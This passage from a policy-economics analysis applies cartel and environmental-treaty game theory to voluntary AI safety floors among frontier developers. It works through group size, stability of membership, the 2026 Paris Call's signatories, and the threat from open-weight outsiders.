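In the price cartel, a member that cheats in a larger group can take more customers and has a smaller share to lose. In the model with shared benefits, a developer that drops its own effort saves the same amount at any group size, but it loses the extra effort of the n − 1 others if the agreement collapses. This advantage of a large group disappears if its members use it to set a higher floor. Each unit of effort benefits more developers in a larger group, so the jointly best floor rises to n, and at that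 floor the threshold stays at one half.

The favourable result requires that every breach is visible and that every member responds. If only m of the others respond, the threshold becomes (s − 1)/(2m), so six labs need as much patience as two if only one of the others would respond to a breach. Larger groups also produce more false alarms. If each lab independently sets off a false alarm in 5% of periods, at least one occurs in about 10% of periods with two labs and 26% with six. Each member must also trust more partners, and in the experiment by Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, increasing the group from two players to four almost eliminated cooperation.

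LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, also find that small groups favour cooperation, but for a different reason. In their simulations, AI researchers decide whether to follow an ethical norm, and the norm succeeds if a large enough share of the group follows it. If it fails, everyone may suffer a loss. Cooperation does best when the group is small, researchers give up little by following the norm, and they think failure is likely to hurt them. Nobody retaliates in this model, so a researcher can affect the outcome only by bringing the group up to the required share, which is less likely in a large group.

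AI developers benefit from one another's safety work, as in the model with shared benefits, but they also compete for the same customers, as members of a price cartel do. The fiercer that competition is, the more a large group of developers will behave like a price cartel.

### Who joins and who stays out

The discussion so far has covered only developers that belong to the agreement. But a developer can refuse to join, and it may do very well if others keep the floor without it. Economists studied this problem in cartels that set a price while smaller firms outside sold as much as they liked at that price. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) found that all firms gain from such a cartel and that the outsiders gain disproportionately.

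A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. d’Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel, though possibly a small one, always exists when there is a finite number of firms with the same costs. If firms join one at a time for as long as the next one gains by joining, the process stops when no outsider wants to join. No member wants to leave either, because the last firm to join gained by joining and all the members are alike.

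Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked the same question about countries that share a natural resource. The model with shared benefits shows how the answer can come out. Suppose k of n developers join and choose the floor that is best for the members together, which is s = k. Outsiders stay at 1. A member then gets k²/2 + n − k. If it leaves, the remaining members lower their floor to k − 1, and it gets (k − 1)² + n − k + 1/2. It stays only if

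(k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0,

so no agreement with more than three members is stable, whether there are six developers or sixty. The table shows the payoffs with six. If nobody joins, each gets 5.5.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 18 | – | 25.5 |

With three members, the six developers get 32% of what they could gain from full cooperation. Ten developers would get 12%. Barrett likewise concluded that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource, both in a membership model like this one and in a repeated game in which the parties could renegotiate.

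This seems to contradict the formula for group size, by which six labs with a δ of 0.5 could keep a floor of 6. The two results assume different responses when a lab leaves. If the other five drop to 1, the lab that left gets 5.5 a period afterwards, instead of 18. If they keep a floor of 5, it gets 25.5. Keeping that floor is also better for the five, who get 13.5 each, so their threat to drop to 1 is hard to believe. A floor for a large group therefore needs a penalty that falls on the lab that leaves.

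The pledges of 2026 attracted many members but require little of them. Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies and notes that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promises a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of frontier models, but Stanciuc reports that it sets no shared risk limits. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the call remains open to new signatories.

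Companies give up very little by joining such an agreement, so the list of signatories is a poor guide to who would keep a 25% floor. Google and Meta signed the White House Accord, so their absence from Paris doesn't show that they reject all common commitments. No Chinese developer signed either document.

### How close an outsider can come

In the model with shared benefits, members gain from a floor of s as long as there are more than (s + 1)/2 of them, so two members are enough for a floor of 2, whatever the outsiders do. Outsiders threaten the floor mainly because they compete for customers and one of them may reach the frontier.

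Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their models (the numbers needed to run a copy), and their best models are some months behind the frontier. Suppose the members take the compute for a 25% floor from capability research, as in one of Gan's cases, and so advance at 77% of their former speed. An outsider that keeps its full speed would then catch up in about 13 months if it started three months behind, and in about 27 if it started six months behind. If the members instead take the compute from serving customers, they keep their head start but may lose some business.

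Suppose also that each member earns 10 a year under the floor while it is ahead. By racing from the start, the members would keep their head start and earn 6 a year. If they keep the floor until the outsider catches up and then race, they earn some lower amount Q from then on, because they have a new equal. The floor is worth keeping if the head start lasts τ years and

e^(−ρτ) ≤ 4/(10 − Q).

The table turns this into the smallest head start that makes the floor worthwhile.

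| Effective discount rate ρ | If Q = 5 | If Q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 0.45 | 1.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 0.20 | 3.0 months | 9.4 months |

An outsider three months behind would be too close in some of these cases but not in others. Patience usually helps sustain a floor, but here it makes the floor harder to sustain, because patient members care more about the years after the outsider has caught up. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because an outsider that advances partly by copying the members' methods will slow down when they do.

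Members could avoid the worst of the loss by returning to full speed while they are still ahead. With a six-month head start, they could keep the floor for 13 months, giving up three months of their lead. But if everyone can work out when the floor will end, the problem of a known last round returns.

The shared risk of disaster sets a different limit, because the members' restraint stops protecting anyone once a racing outsider has overtaken them. An outsider that publishes its model's weights could cause harm sooner, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. The risk of such misuse depends on how close the outsider's model is to the first dangerous level of capability, regardless of the members' lead.

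Members could try to make staying out less attractive. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, perhaps through trade restrictions, but warns that strong restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI, in which a coalition of democracies would admit only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. A developer that wanted customers in those countries would then have to meet the standards, wherever it was based.

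Governments would have to impose such a rule, and it would work better against companies that sell a service than against those that give their models away. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* concedes that open-weight models already in circulation have significant potential for harm, and no border measure can exclude a file that users have already downloaded.
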